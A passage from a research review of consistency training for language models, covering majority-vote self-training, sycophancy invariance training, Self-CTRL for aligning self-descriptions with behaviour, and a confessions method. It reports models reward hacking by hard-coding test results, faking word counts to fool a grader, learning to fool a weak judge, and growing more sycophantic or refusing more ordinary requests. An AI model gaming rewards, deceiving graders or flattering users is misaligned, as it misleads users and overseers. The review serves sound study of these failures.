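Trainers can also drop the validator, put the same question to a model many times, and reward it for giving matching answers. Related methods train the model to give the same answer when a question is reworded, or to give answers to different questions that don't contradict each other. All of these are forms of the consistency objective φ, and none needs an answer key.

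### Voting on an answer

When a model solves a maths problem several times, its most common answer is usually more reliable than any single one. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 83 problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition. Single attempts were right 66.0% of the time, while the most common answer from 32 attempts was right on 83.1% of the problems. Researchers train models on the most common answer to gain some of that extra accuracy in a single attempt.

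Self-consistency preference optimisation (ScPO), which Prasad and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds a DPO pair from each vote. As Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Semantic Voting*, the most common answer becomes the preferred output and the least common one becomes the rejected output. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, the vote supplies a reward. If the model writes n responses to a question, then

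$$\hat{a}=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{ans}(y_i)=a],\qquad r(y_i)=\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{ans}(y_i)=\hat{a}]$$

The reward is 1 if a response gives the majority answer â and 0 otherwise. The method can train on the test questions themselves because it doesn't use their correct answers.

Consider a cyclist who rides to a village at 20 km/h and returns by the same road at 30 km/h. The average speed is 24 km/h, because the slower leg takes longer, but it is tempting to average the two speeds and say 25. Suppose a model's ten responses contain five answers of 25, three of 24 and two of 50, in line with its underlying probabilities. The average reward r̄ is 0.5. In a simple picture of training, each answer a has an adjustable score, its probability p<sub>a</sub> is proportional to the exponential of that score, and one update changes the score by

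$$\Delta z_a = p_a\,(r_a-\bar{r})$$

This adds 0.25 to the score of 25 and subtracts 0.15 from that of 24 and 0.10 from that of 50. If the vote comes out the same way again, the probabilities change as follows:

| Answer | Before training | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km/h (wrong) | 50.0% | 59.4% | 67.8% |
| 24 km/h (right) | 30.0% | 23.9% | 18.6% |
| 50 km/h (wrong) | 20.0% | 16.7% | 13.6% |

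The expected reward rises from 0.50 to 0.68 while accuracy falls from 30% to 19%. ScPO would pair a response whose answer is 25 with one whose answer is 50, so the comparison wouldn't include the right answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves the general result that under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

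So the value of the vote depends on how often the majority is right. Gkountouras and colleagues measured that value for their own training method. A frozen copy of the model reads one solution that reached the majority answer, then gives probabilities for each next token in all of the model's responses. The model learns to match those probabilities without seeing the solution. This raised accuracy on the AMC problems from 66.0% to 76.5%, compared with 70.3% for TTRL. ScPO reached only 66.4%, but its filter left only 12 pairs to train on.

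They then sorted 1,493 cases, each a question put to one of three models, by the state of the vote before training:

| Majority answer before training | Cases | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with at least half the votes | 875 | +4.3 |
| Right, with fewer than half | 239 | +21.5 |
| Wrong, with fewer than half | 338 | +2.6 |
| Wrong, with at least half | 41 | −3.0 |

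When at least half of the responses agreed, the majority was right in 96% of cases, so agreement was good evidence that an answer was correct for these models on these maths and science questions. On a subject with a popular misconception, a strong majority could be wrong much more often. The small gain on questions where a weak majority was wrong probably came from the solution's reasoning. When the frozen copy saw only the majority answer, the model gained about a third as much on the AMC problems.

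Voting only works when answers match exactly, and translations and summaries rarely do. Jiang and colleagues instead score each response by how similar its meaning is to that of the others, then use DPO to train the model to prefer the highest-scoring response over the lowest. On a standard measure of overlap with human translations from German, Qwen-7B improved from 16.4 to 20.2, but Llama-8B improved only from 20.2 to 20.8.

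### The same answer with or without a hint

*Invariance training* trains a model to give the same answer when an irrelevant detail of the question is changed. Pres and colleagues treat *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, as a failure of this invariance.

Chua and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) in 2024. Africa and Mani (2026), who used it in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, illustrate it with two prompts. The clean prompt x<sub>c</sub> asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which is 7. In the wrapped prompt x<sub>w</sub>, a user suggests that it is 14 and asks whether this is right. The model answers the clean prompt, and training makes that answer, y<sub>c</sub>, more probable after the wrapped one. In its simplest form, the loss is

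$$-\log p_\theta(y_c\mid x_w)$$

Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced in 2025, works on the network's internal activity instead of its output. If h<sub>ℓ</sub>(x) is the activity in layer ℓ while the model reads x, the method minimises

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big\lVert h_\ell(x_w)-h_\ell(x_c)\big\rVert^2$$

over all L layers. The clean side stays fixed, so the model learns to process the wrapped prompt as if the hint were absent.

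Both methods train the model to match its own behaviour on the clean prompt, whether or not that behaviour is right. If the model answers 14 to the clean prompt and the user correctly suggests 7, the training teaches it to keep answering 14. The methods also assume that the hint carries no information. This is reasonable when the hint is an opinion about a sum, but a user who says they have measured a room is giving evidence that a good answer about its size should take into account.

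### Training on what a statement implies

A model can also contradict itself across different questions, for instance by accepting a statement and rejecting something that follows from it. *Deductive closure training* (Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by having the model write statements that follow from or contradict a starting statement, then estimate how likely each one is to be true. A program finds the most probable combination that contains no contradiction, and the model trains on that combination.

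Pres and colleagues give the example of teaching a model that "Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan", after which it should reject statements that contradict this. As it happens, the sentence is false, since Meiji's son Taishō succeeded him in 1912. Suppose a model gives the sentence a probability of 0.6 and gives 0.7 to the statement that Taishō succeeded Meiji as emperor. They can't both be true. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the consistent combinations have these probabilities:

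- Meiji was the last emperor, and Taishō did not succeed him: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18;
- Meiji was not the last, and Taishō succeeded him: 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28;
- both statements are false: 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

The method would choose the combination with 0.28 and correct the model's mistake. But if the trainers supply the sentence about Meiji as a fact to learn, the only consistent option left is to deny that Taishō succeeded him. The model would then be wrong about both emperors, even though its answers would not contradict each other.

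### What happens when the training runs long

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority votes. At each step, the model wrote 32 responses to each of 16 problems and was rewarded for each response that gave the most common answer to its problem. Its accuracy on held-out competition problems peaked at roughly double its starting level. With two of the three training datasets, it did about as well as a model trained on the correct answers.

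The third collection, DAPO, contained 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then fell sharply as the reward jumped. By step 1,200, the model was responding to every problem with incoherent text followed by the answer 1.

This is trivial agreement. A model that always answers 1 always matches the majority vote among its own answers, so it earns the maximum reward whatever the question. The penalty for drift was too weak to prevent this. With its coefficient β at 0.001, the best trade-off between reward and drift multiplies the odds of a rewarded answer by e<sup>1000</sup>.

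Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse within their training budget. They could stop training at the peak, which they located using real answers to 1% of the problems. They could train on only the easiest third of the problems. Or they could take all the votes from the original model before training began. Those votes differ from problem to problem and stay fixed as the model changes, so giving the same answer to every problem no longer earns a high reward. However, where the original model's majority answer was wrong, training still rewards that wrong answer.

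Later work found the same failure in other models. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model that was trained to match the majority vote among its own answers. It worked through a problem correctly and then gave 0 as its final answer. Rewarding agreement between answers had made the final answer disagree with the rationale. The paper's method uses the vote on a rephrased question as the label for the original, and training remained stable in the experiments. But a model that always answered 0 would still match the vote on both versions, so the objective doesn't rule out collapse.

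In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that voting produced lasting gains only for Qwen2.5-Math, a family of models with extra pretraining on mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while on science questions, then converged on a single output after about 500 steps.

The researchers trace the difference to the models' written reasoning. On maths problems, Llama's correct answers followed from its reasoning less often than Qwen's did. When the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on 43,500 maths problems with full written reasoning, voting began to help it. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions did not have this effect. So whether agreement between answers is worth rewarding may depend partly on how well a model's answers follow from its reasoning.

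Rahman and colleagues call this match faithfulness, but their judge checked only whether the reasoning supported the answer, not whether the reasoning had produced it. The full reasoning may also have helped simply by teaching Llama more mathematics. The researchers kept only examples with correct final answers, so their method depends on an answer key at an earlier stage.

### Consistency training on deliberately flawed models

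Training a model to agree with itself might reinforce faults other than wrong answers. Africa and Mani fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four faults, then trained them for consistency and measured whether the fault grew or shrank.

- *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. These models learned from examples of cheating on coding tasks, such as hard-coding the expected results of a program's tests. The evaluation used 24 tasks, including some that let the model choose a lenient grader.
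- *Emergent misalignment* is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of harmful example. These models learned to give risky financial advice, then answered 56 open questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world.
- For *sycophancy*, the models saw about 20 problems in which a user gave the correct greatest common divisor and the assistant confirmed it. In the test, the user's answer was wrong.
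- A *spurious correlation* is an accidental pattern in the training data. In these restaurant reviews, the word "ambiance" always went with a good rating, and the test reversed the pattern.

Each flawed model then trained on new examples it had produced by one of five methods. In *self-confidence*, the model wrote three responses and kept the one it gave the highest average log-probability per token. In *diverse decoding*, it generated responses in three different ways and a separate ranking model picked one. In *multi-view consistency*, it kept a direct answer only if that answer matched the one it gave after step-by-step reasoning or in a structured data format. In *self-refinement*, it revised its own draft, and in *self-rewarding*, it put a score from 0 to 5 in front of its response. The researchers also tested BCT and ACT.

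The table gives the average change in each fault, in percentage points, for models of up to 20 billion parameters. The third column also includes the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Fault | Rate before | Runs in which it fell | Five self-labelling methods | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | 63% of 175 | −9.1 | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | 72% of 160 | −1.8 | −17.5 | −17.2 |
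| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | 50% of 173 | −0.3 | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | 25% of 174 | +4.2 | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but it usually didn't reduce sycophancy, which rose on average. Results varied widely between runs. For example, diverse decoding cut reward hacking by an average of 27.7 points, with a standard deviation of 28.6. If sycophancy stayed the same in any runs, those runs count as failures to reduce it, so the number of failures somewhat exaggerates how often sycophancy rose.

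The large improvements from BCT and ACT may partly reflect damage to the models rather than better conduct. A model that can no longer do the tasks may also be unable to cheat at them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, models trained with BCT averaged 25.7% and those trained with ACT 28.2%, compared with about 52% for the other methods. A second breakdown of the exam scores, by model, doesn't match these averages, so the extent of the damage is unclear.

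### Why sycophancy grew

Africa and Mani first consider whether the selection of responses explains the results. Let s be a response's score, such as the model's confidence in it, and let η(s) be the probability that a response with that score shows the fault. They prove that if η rises with s, choosing the highest-scoring of k responses makes the fault more common, and more so as k grows. Suppose that half of a model's responses are high-scoring and 80% of those are sycophantic, compared with 40% of the rest. The overall rate is 60%. The best of three responses is a high-scoring one 7 times out of 8, so the rate among selected responses is

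$$\tfrac{7}{8}\times 0.8+\tfrac{1}{8}\times 0.4 = 0.75$$

But in most of their measurements, η barely changed, and training on a single unselected response often reduced reward hacking about as much as choosing among several. They conclude that most of the effect comes from training a model on its own output.

As a control, they trained models on their own single most likely response to each prompt. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points on average and sycophancy by 0.7. They infer that selecting or refining responses causes sycophancy to grow. The evidence for this is weak, because only multi-view consistency produced significantly more sycophancy than the control (p = 0.042), and sycophancy fell in just 30% of the control runs.

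Their broader explanation is that consistency training strengthens whatever is already stable under the variations it uses. Reward hacking takes many forms and varies from one response to the next, so training the responses to agree with each other weakens it. Sycophantic replies follow a nearly fixed pattern of validation and praise, so the same fault appears under every variation and training reinforces it.

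To support this, they compared the training examples that an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model produced from the same prompts. The two models' examples differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models instead of testing whether one model's behaviour stays the same when the wording or format changes.

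The results for the largest models are also hard to predict from this explanation. In the 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23.0 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models cheat more coherently, which would make the behaviour more stable. This suggestion fits their account, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and they ran each combination of model and method only once.

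BCT and ACT increased sycophancy in Africa and Mani's models, although Irpan and colleagues had used this kind of training to reduce it. Africa and Mani say that the earlier work started from ordinary models, which were mostly free of sycophancy on clean prompts, while their own models were often sycophantic even on those. But their example of a clean prompt only asks for a greatest common divisor, so it gives the model no opinion to agree with. If the model answers 7, BCT should teach it to answer 7 even when a user suggests 14. General damage to the models' arithmetic might explain the increase better.

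The effect of the starting point is clearer in the five self-labelling methods. They raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the flawed version of Llama-3.1-8B but barely changed it (−0.2) in the flawed version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned from human preferences. Africa and Mani recommend correcting faults like sycophancy before consistency training and testing for them again afterwards.

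A sycophantic model could pass a test of statements against actions without any such correction. It might say that it confirms users' answers, then confirm a user's wrong answer that the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is 14, and do both however the question is worded. Its self-description would be accurate, but the user would still have the wrong answer. Agreement is therefore not enough to show that a model's statements about the world are true or that it behaves well. Someone also has to work out the divisor and check how the model treats a user who gets it wrong.

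## Training self-descriptions and behaviour to predict each other

If a model describes itself as confirming users' answers, right or wrong, that description predicts how it will behave in other conversations. Trainers can run those conversations to check the prediction and, if it is wrong, correct the description, the behaviour or both. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that can make any of these corrections using the same score. Earlier work mostly trained the descriptions, which required a record of correct answers.

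### Learning from a record

The simplest way to teach a model about its own behaviour is to log what it does and then train it on questions about the log. Binder, Chua and colleagues did this in *Looking Inward* (2024) with GPT-4o and other models. If a model completed "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", for example, the researchers would ask it in a separate conversation for the second character of the answer it would give to that prompt, and fine-tune it to reply "u". The training targeted only these predictions, which the model had to make without writing out any reasoning. After 30,000 such examples, GPT-4o's average accuracy on held-out datasets had risen from 32.6% to 49.4%.

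To test whether the models used anything beyond their training data, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained to predict Llama, reached 31.8%. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. The researchers call this *introspection*, meaning access to facts about oneself that a second model can't work out from the same training data.

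One possible explanation is that the model simulates itself, computing an answer such as "Fuji" internally and then reading off the second letter. If so, its advantage over another model in predicting its own behaviour may require very little self-knowledge. Each model would answer the hypothetical question by internally answering the original one, which tends to give the right prediction for itself and the wrong one for a different model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* raises a related objection, that such an advantage could come from inherent differences between the two models.

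Self-simulation would also explain where the method failed. Trained models did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked about the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story. These outputs are too long to compute in one internal step. The models also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway its answer, and GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy.

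Training only a model's behaviour can also change its self-description. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to choose the riskier of two options, using examples that avoided words such as "risk". Asked for one word to describe its attitude to risk, the model answered "bold", "aggressive" or "reckless" 97% of the time. A version trained on the safer options always answered "cautious". The risk-seeking model also became more likely to describe a user's friend Lucy as risk-seeking, until the researchers added examples of other people making ordinary choices.

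Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could report the numerical weights behind their choices. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each random weights between −100 and 100 for five features, such as ceiling height. Each decision-maker preferred the option with the higher weighted sum. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing them the weights. They then used a new set of choices to estimate the weights the models had learned, and asked the models to report those weights in fresh conversations.

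GPT-4o's reports correlated with its learned weights at r = 0.54 and GPT-4o-mini's at 0.50. The researchers then trained both models to report the correct weights for half of the decision-makers, and the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. They could train the reports directly because they had set the weights themselves. The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, since the weights were random and the original models' reports correlated with them at no more than 0.10.

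In their last experiment, Plunkett and colleagues tested the models on 100 new decision-makers whose preferences the models had to supply themselves. Training on reports raised the correlation between the preferences the models reported and those shown in their choices from 0.46 to 0.71 in one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the other. But another model might guess the preferences of a character such as Jean Valjean just as well, and the training may only have taught the models to use the scale better. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect, because training on choices may have made them tend to report matching preferences without introspection.

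### When the behaviour moves

Training a model to describe itself can also change its behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on their own measured rates of behaviours such as caving to pushback. The models learned to predict these rates, but the training also shifted their behaviour, so the new descriptions were partly out of date. Measuring and training again could shift the behaviour again. Trainers need a *fixed point*, a description that is still true after the model has been trained on it.

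The gains were also narrow. Training on rates improved reports of rates but not predictions about the exact test questions, and training on single prompts improved only predictions about those. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model computes its answer to one prompt in a single pass through the network, so training can connect that answer to a report. The rate at which the model gives in across hundreds of conversations isn't present in any single pass, so training can only teach the model that number as a fact to recall.

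Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found conditions under which single-prompt predictions track changing behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change if they removed part of the prompt, such as a hint. All the labels came from the model before training. A penalty for drift kept its behaviour close to the original, though it still changed slightly. Where the old and new behaviour implied different predictions, the trained model's predictions matched its *new* behaviour 79% of the time for hints on exam questions, 82% for moral judgements of a user's story and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, the predictions matched its old behaviour better.

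Guo and colleagues think the model learns to predict its answer with some of the same internal activity that produces it. To test this, they copied activity from one prompt into another, one position at a time, and measured the effect on the answer and on the prediction. The two effects correlated at 0.89 across positions, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty. In a test with deliberately corrupted labels, predictions tracked current behaviour only if at least about 70% of the labels matched it. Labels from a Llama model also worked, though they agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples, so 70% isn't a general threshold.

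*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes models that learned to predict the effects of many different edits to a prompt. These models then did better on planted hints, which their training had not included. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improves answers about a model's own behaviour across several model families. But its labels only show whether a report predicts the behaviour, not whether it identifies the internal cause.

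### How Self-CTRL works

Self-CTRL (Self-Consistency Training with Reinforcement Learning) generates new behaviour during training, so its record of the model's behaviour doesn't go out of date. It uses pairs of inputs. One input, q, asks how the model handles a class of requests, such as those involving discrimination, and the model writes a description d. The other, x, is a particular request from that class, and the model writes a response y.

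The model produces its self-description d and its behaviour y in separate conversations, so it can't see one while writing the other. If both were in one conversation, the model could read its description and follow it for the next few lines, as models did in the personality tests by Kocielnik and colleagues.

Training maximises J, the expected value of the consistency function φ, which here is high when the description fits the response. The gradient of J has two terms:

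$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\varphi(d,y)\,\big(\underbrace{\nabla\log p_\theta(d\mid q)}_{\text{changes the description}}+\underbrace{\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)}_{\text{changes the behaviour}}\big)\Big]$$

The first term makes a description more probable when it fits what the model did. The second makes a response more probable when it fits what the model said. Because the two terms are separate, trainers can weight them differently:

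$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi\,\nabla\log p_\theta(d\mid q)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

With λ = 0, training targets only the descriptions, with λ = 1 only the behaviour, and with λ = 0.5 both equally. (In the general consistency objective, λ instead set the weight of agreement against other goals.) Both terms act on the same parameters θ, so training one side can still change the other. When training only one side, Pres and colleagues therefore save samples of the other side from the original model and add a penalty if the trained model makes them less probable.

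In one example, a user asks the model to read applicants' personal statements for "cultural fit" and to flag candidates from minority backgrounds who might struggle with a university's traditional values. The untrained model offers to do the analysis even though its rule forbids content that promotes discrimination, so φ is 0. Training either the behaviour or the description raises φ to 1. After behaviour training, the model refuses. After description training, it still agrees to help, but its rule now forbids only things like suicide instructions and recipes for explosives.

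In the experiments with such rules, the model writes eight descriptions and eight responses at each step. The method scores each description against the most probable response, and each response against the most probable description. This takes 16 comparisons, rather than the 64 needed to score every pair. As in GRPO, the update then favours candidates that score above their group's average. However, a single reference response doesn't show how behaviour varies. If a model refuses a request 60% of the time, the reference is a refusal, and "I refuse" fits it at least as well as the more accurate "I usually refuse". Pres and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over all the pairs would better capture the full range of behaviour.

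### Stating the bias of a coin

The first experiment uses coins because a program can score the descriptions exactly. Pres and colleagues invented 100 named coins, each with a fixed probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write sequences of 100 flips for each coin. The behaviour is writing the flips, and the description is a short Python function that states the probability of heads.

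The initial fine-tuning included flips of all 100 coins and the true probabilities for 50 of them, which taught the model how to state a probability. Self-CTRL then trained the model's descriptions of 40 of the other 50, the experimental coins, and held out the remaining 10 for testing.

If the model writes h heads and t tails, a stated probability p scores

$$\varphi=\frac{h\log p+t\log(1-p)}{h+t}$$

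If the model writes 70 heads and 30 tails, stating a 0.2 probability of heads scores −1.19, stating 0.5 scores −0.69, and stating 0.7 scores −0.61, the highest possible. The reward therefore pushes the stated probability towards the share of heads in the model's own flips, without using the coin's true bias.

To measure the fit across coins, the researchers compared s, the probability that the model stated for each coin, with f, the actual share of heads in its flips:

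$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(s_i-f_i)^2}{\sum_i(f_i-\bar f)^2}$$

Here f̄ is the average of the actual shares. R² is 1 if the statements are perfect, 0 if the model states f̄ for every coin, and negative if the statements are less accurate than stating f̄ every time. For example, if three coins come up heads 20%, 50% and 80% of the time and the model states 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, the squared errors add up to 0.27 and the squared deviations from f̄ add up to 0.18, so R² is −0.5. This R² is not the square of a correlation.

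| Coins | Before Self-CTRL | After Self-CTRL | Trained on true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 experimental, against the model's flips | −0.23 | 0.65 | |
| 40 experimental, against the true bias | −0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 10 held-out, against the model's flips | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 10 held-out, against the true bias | | 0.63 | 0.69 |

Before Self-CTRL, the model could write flips with roughly the right share of heads but couldn't state that share. The comparison model in the last column learned to recite the true probabilities of all 90 coins outside the held-out set, but did about as well as Self-CTRL on the held-out coins. With only ten held-out coins, the differences between 0.64 and 0.62, or 0.63 and 0.69, mean little.

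The held-out result is the most informative one because the models' statements about those coins must have drawn on something learned from the flips. The coins' names gave no clue to their biases, and neither model had trained on a stated probability for any held-out coin. Coin biases may be unusually easy to report, though, because a coin's bias is close to the probability that the model gives to "H" as the next symbol, which the network computes in a single pass. By Blandfort and Pawar's reasoning, a rule that covers hundreds of different requests should be harder to report.

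### Stating rules for refusals

The second experiment covers such rules. Pres and colleagues took requests from SpecEval, a dataset that tests whether models follow principles of conduct, and sorted them into ten categories, such as privacy and hostile communication. They trained the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 756 requests from eight categories and held out the other two. For each category, they asked the model to describe in two or three sentences what it will not write, what it will write and under what conditions.

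The researchers used eight language-model judges because no program can tell whether a response fits a rule like this. The judges are copies of the model itself with different instructions. Four favour a moral theory, such as utilitarianism or care ethics, and four reject one. Each decides whether the response complies with the stated rule, and φ is their average score.

The main test used 400 new requests that a well-behaved model could reasonably either answer or refuse. Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted what the model would do with each one, first without the model's rule and then with it. The *normalised simulatability gain* is

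$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

where A is the accuracy of the predictions. It is 1 if the rule removes every error, 0 if it makes no difference and negative if it makes the predictions worse.

A second test measured how often the model complied with requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. In a third, Gemini read the model's rule and wrote requests that, according to the rule, the model would refuse. The researchers counted how many of these the model refused. They also counted refusals of ordinary, harmless requests.

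| What training targeted | Simulatability gain | Harmful requests that succeeded | Refusals predicted by the rule that occurred | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.09 | 15% | 36% | 1% or 3% |
| Descriptions (λ = 0) | 0.81 | under 15% | 92% | 3% |
| Both (λ = 0.5) | 0.66 | 3.5% | 91% | 7% |
| Behaviour (λ = 1) | −0.29 | 0.5% | 62% | 10% |

The paper gives two different figures for how often the untrained model refused ordinary requests. The model's score on MMLU, a general exam, stayed within about two percentage points of its original 62% in every case.

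The three versions of the method made the model better at different things. Training the descriptions made the model's rules far more useful for Gemini's predictions but made the model only slightly safer. Training the behaviour led the model to refuse nearly all of the harmful requests, but reading the rule still made Gemini's predictions worse.

Pres and colleagues attribute the last result partly to the formula. The untrained model's rules are vague, so training its responses to fit them pushes it towards generally cautious behaviour, which Gemini can predict without reading any rule. Gemini's accuracy without the rule rose from 73.0% to 78.5%, which left less room for the rule to improve it. This explains a gain near zero, but not one of −0.29. The formula and these figures imply that Gemini was right about 72% of the time when it read the behaviour-trained model's rule, roughly six points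 worse than without it, so reading the rule must have led it to wrong predictions on some requests. The researchers also suggest that the model had learned to follow its rules on the training requests but not on new ones, which fits the negative gain better.

Pres and colleagues' position paper suggested that training either self-descriptions or behaviour would help the other. The results only partly support this. Training behaviour made the model easier to predict, but not from its own descriptions.

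A comparison model trained without any stated rule did slightly better than behaviour training on the third test. Its reward came from a judge that assessed, without seeing a description, whether the model would endorse giving the response. The researchers suggest that the model already has some usable sense of its own policy, which a single sampled rule can narrow unhelpfully. Alternatively, both methods may have mostly taught general caution, and the stated rule may have added noise. Either way, this test provides no evidence that the content of the descriptions improved the behaviour.

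### Agreement that tells an observer nothing

In early attempts, the models often gave "be safe" as their principle for every kind of request. Almost any response fits that rule if the judge interprets safety loosely enough. A model could also say it refuses every request and then refuse them all. Pres and colleagues used several measures to make such trivial agreement harder to achieve.

Some of these measures affect the descriptions. The researchers merged overlapping principles into the ten broad categories so that the model couldn't give the same answer to all of them, and asked for concrete conditions instead of a principle. They used a mixed jury because judges with different moral views should disagree about whether a response fits "be safe", which lowers the average score.

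To discourage blanket refusal, the researchers added a second judge whenever training targeted behaviour:

$$r=r_{\text{jury}}+0.4\,r_{\text{engage}}$$

The second term is high if the model makes a real attempt at the request, or if it refuses and its stated rule calls for a refusal. This leaves a loophole when training can change both the rule and the behaviour, because a model whose rule is to refuse everything gets the full score for refusing. The researchers also kept training the model on ordinary instructions and helpful replies, which directly discourages blanket refusal regardless of the stated rule.

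Pres and colleagues conclude that the method works only if the training data include both requests the model complies with and requests it refuses. When they repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, the model complied with nearly all the training requests, so a vague rule scored as well as a specific one. Consistency was high from the start, and the rules did little to help Gemini.

Some trivial agreement remained in Llama too. One request asked for a company policy that gives an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritise. After description training, the model wrote the policy, and its rule for requests about AI identity and human control now forbade instructions for hacking credit-card systems, descriptions of suicide methods and instructions for physical harm. After behaviour training, the model refused to write the policy, and its rule forbade claims of human-like consciousness.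 Neither rule mentions giving authority to an AI. All eight judges passed both versions, although their instructions were to fail any rule that wasn't relevant to the request.

These judges check whether a response breaks the rule, which is a weaker test than whether the rule predicts the response. For example, a prohibition on hacking instructions is compatible with both writing the policy and refusing to write it. Pres and colleagues had tried asking judges how likely a response was under the rule, as in the coin experiment, but the scores varied too little to be useful. They say the method's biggest limitation is that it no longer measures how well the rule predicts the response.

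The high simulatability gain is evidence that the new rules carry information, since Gemini wasn't part of the jury and its accuracy rose to about 95%. But that information may be quite simple. If the model complies with most borderline requests, a rule that forbids only extreme harms will lead Gemini to guess "comply" almost every time and usually be right. The third test has a similar weakness. After description training, the rule on long-term risks forbade instructions for creating a deadly pandemic, and Gemini's matching test request asked how to engineer a highly lethal virus. Many models would refuse that request regardless of their self-descriptions. An auditor would still benefit from knowing that the model refuses only extreme requests, but the rule doesn't mention screening applicants for cultural fit, so the auditor would have to infer from that omission that the model will do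 it.

### Rewarding the report separately

In Self-CTRL, one score can change both a model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that rewards the two separately. A version of GPT-5 Thinking first answered the user and then, when asked, wrote a *confession*. The confession listed the instructions that the answer should have followed, assessed whether it had followed each one, and noted any uncertainties. A separate reward model scored the confession for honesty alone. This score never affected the reward for the answer, so the model lost no reward by admitting a fault.

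In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences, which might fool a careless grader, but it did not get the counts right. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

The honesty reward applies only to the report, while the answer still trains on its usual reward. The method needs no ground-truth labels for whether the model obeyed its instructions. Instead, the judge rewards reports that are complete and supported by evidence. This assumes that a true report is easier to produce than a coherent false one.

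OpenAI tested this assumption by training both the answers and the confessions with a weak judge that the model could fool. The model learned to fool the judge with its answers, which the judge rated higher as training went on while a stronger evaluator rated them lower. Over the same period, the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. Telling the truth was apparently an easier way to earn the confession reward than fooling the judge.

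Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it failed to admit depends on how often it broke instructions. If it did so in a fifth of cases, that share would be 22%. OpenAI attributes most of these omissions to ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed, rather than to attempts to mislead.

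Confessing is easier than producing the descriptions in Self-CTRL, because the model can reread the answer it is reporting on. The word counts in the letter can be checked from the text alone, so an accurate confession shows that the model will report a visible fault, but not that it could have predicted it. Confessing also leaves the letter's sentences at the wrong length, and the confession reward does not train the model to count the words correctly next time.

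## When training for agreement removes evidence

After most of this training, a model's statements and actions agree more than before, at least on the measure the trainers chose. Such agreement can be evidence of belief, as when a person walks onto ice they have called safe, but a short argument from probability suggests that training for agreement makes it much weaker evidence.

### The argument from likelihood

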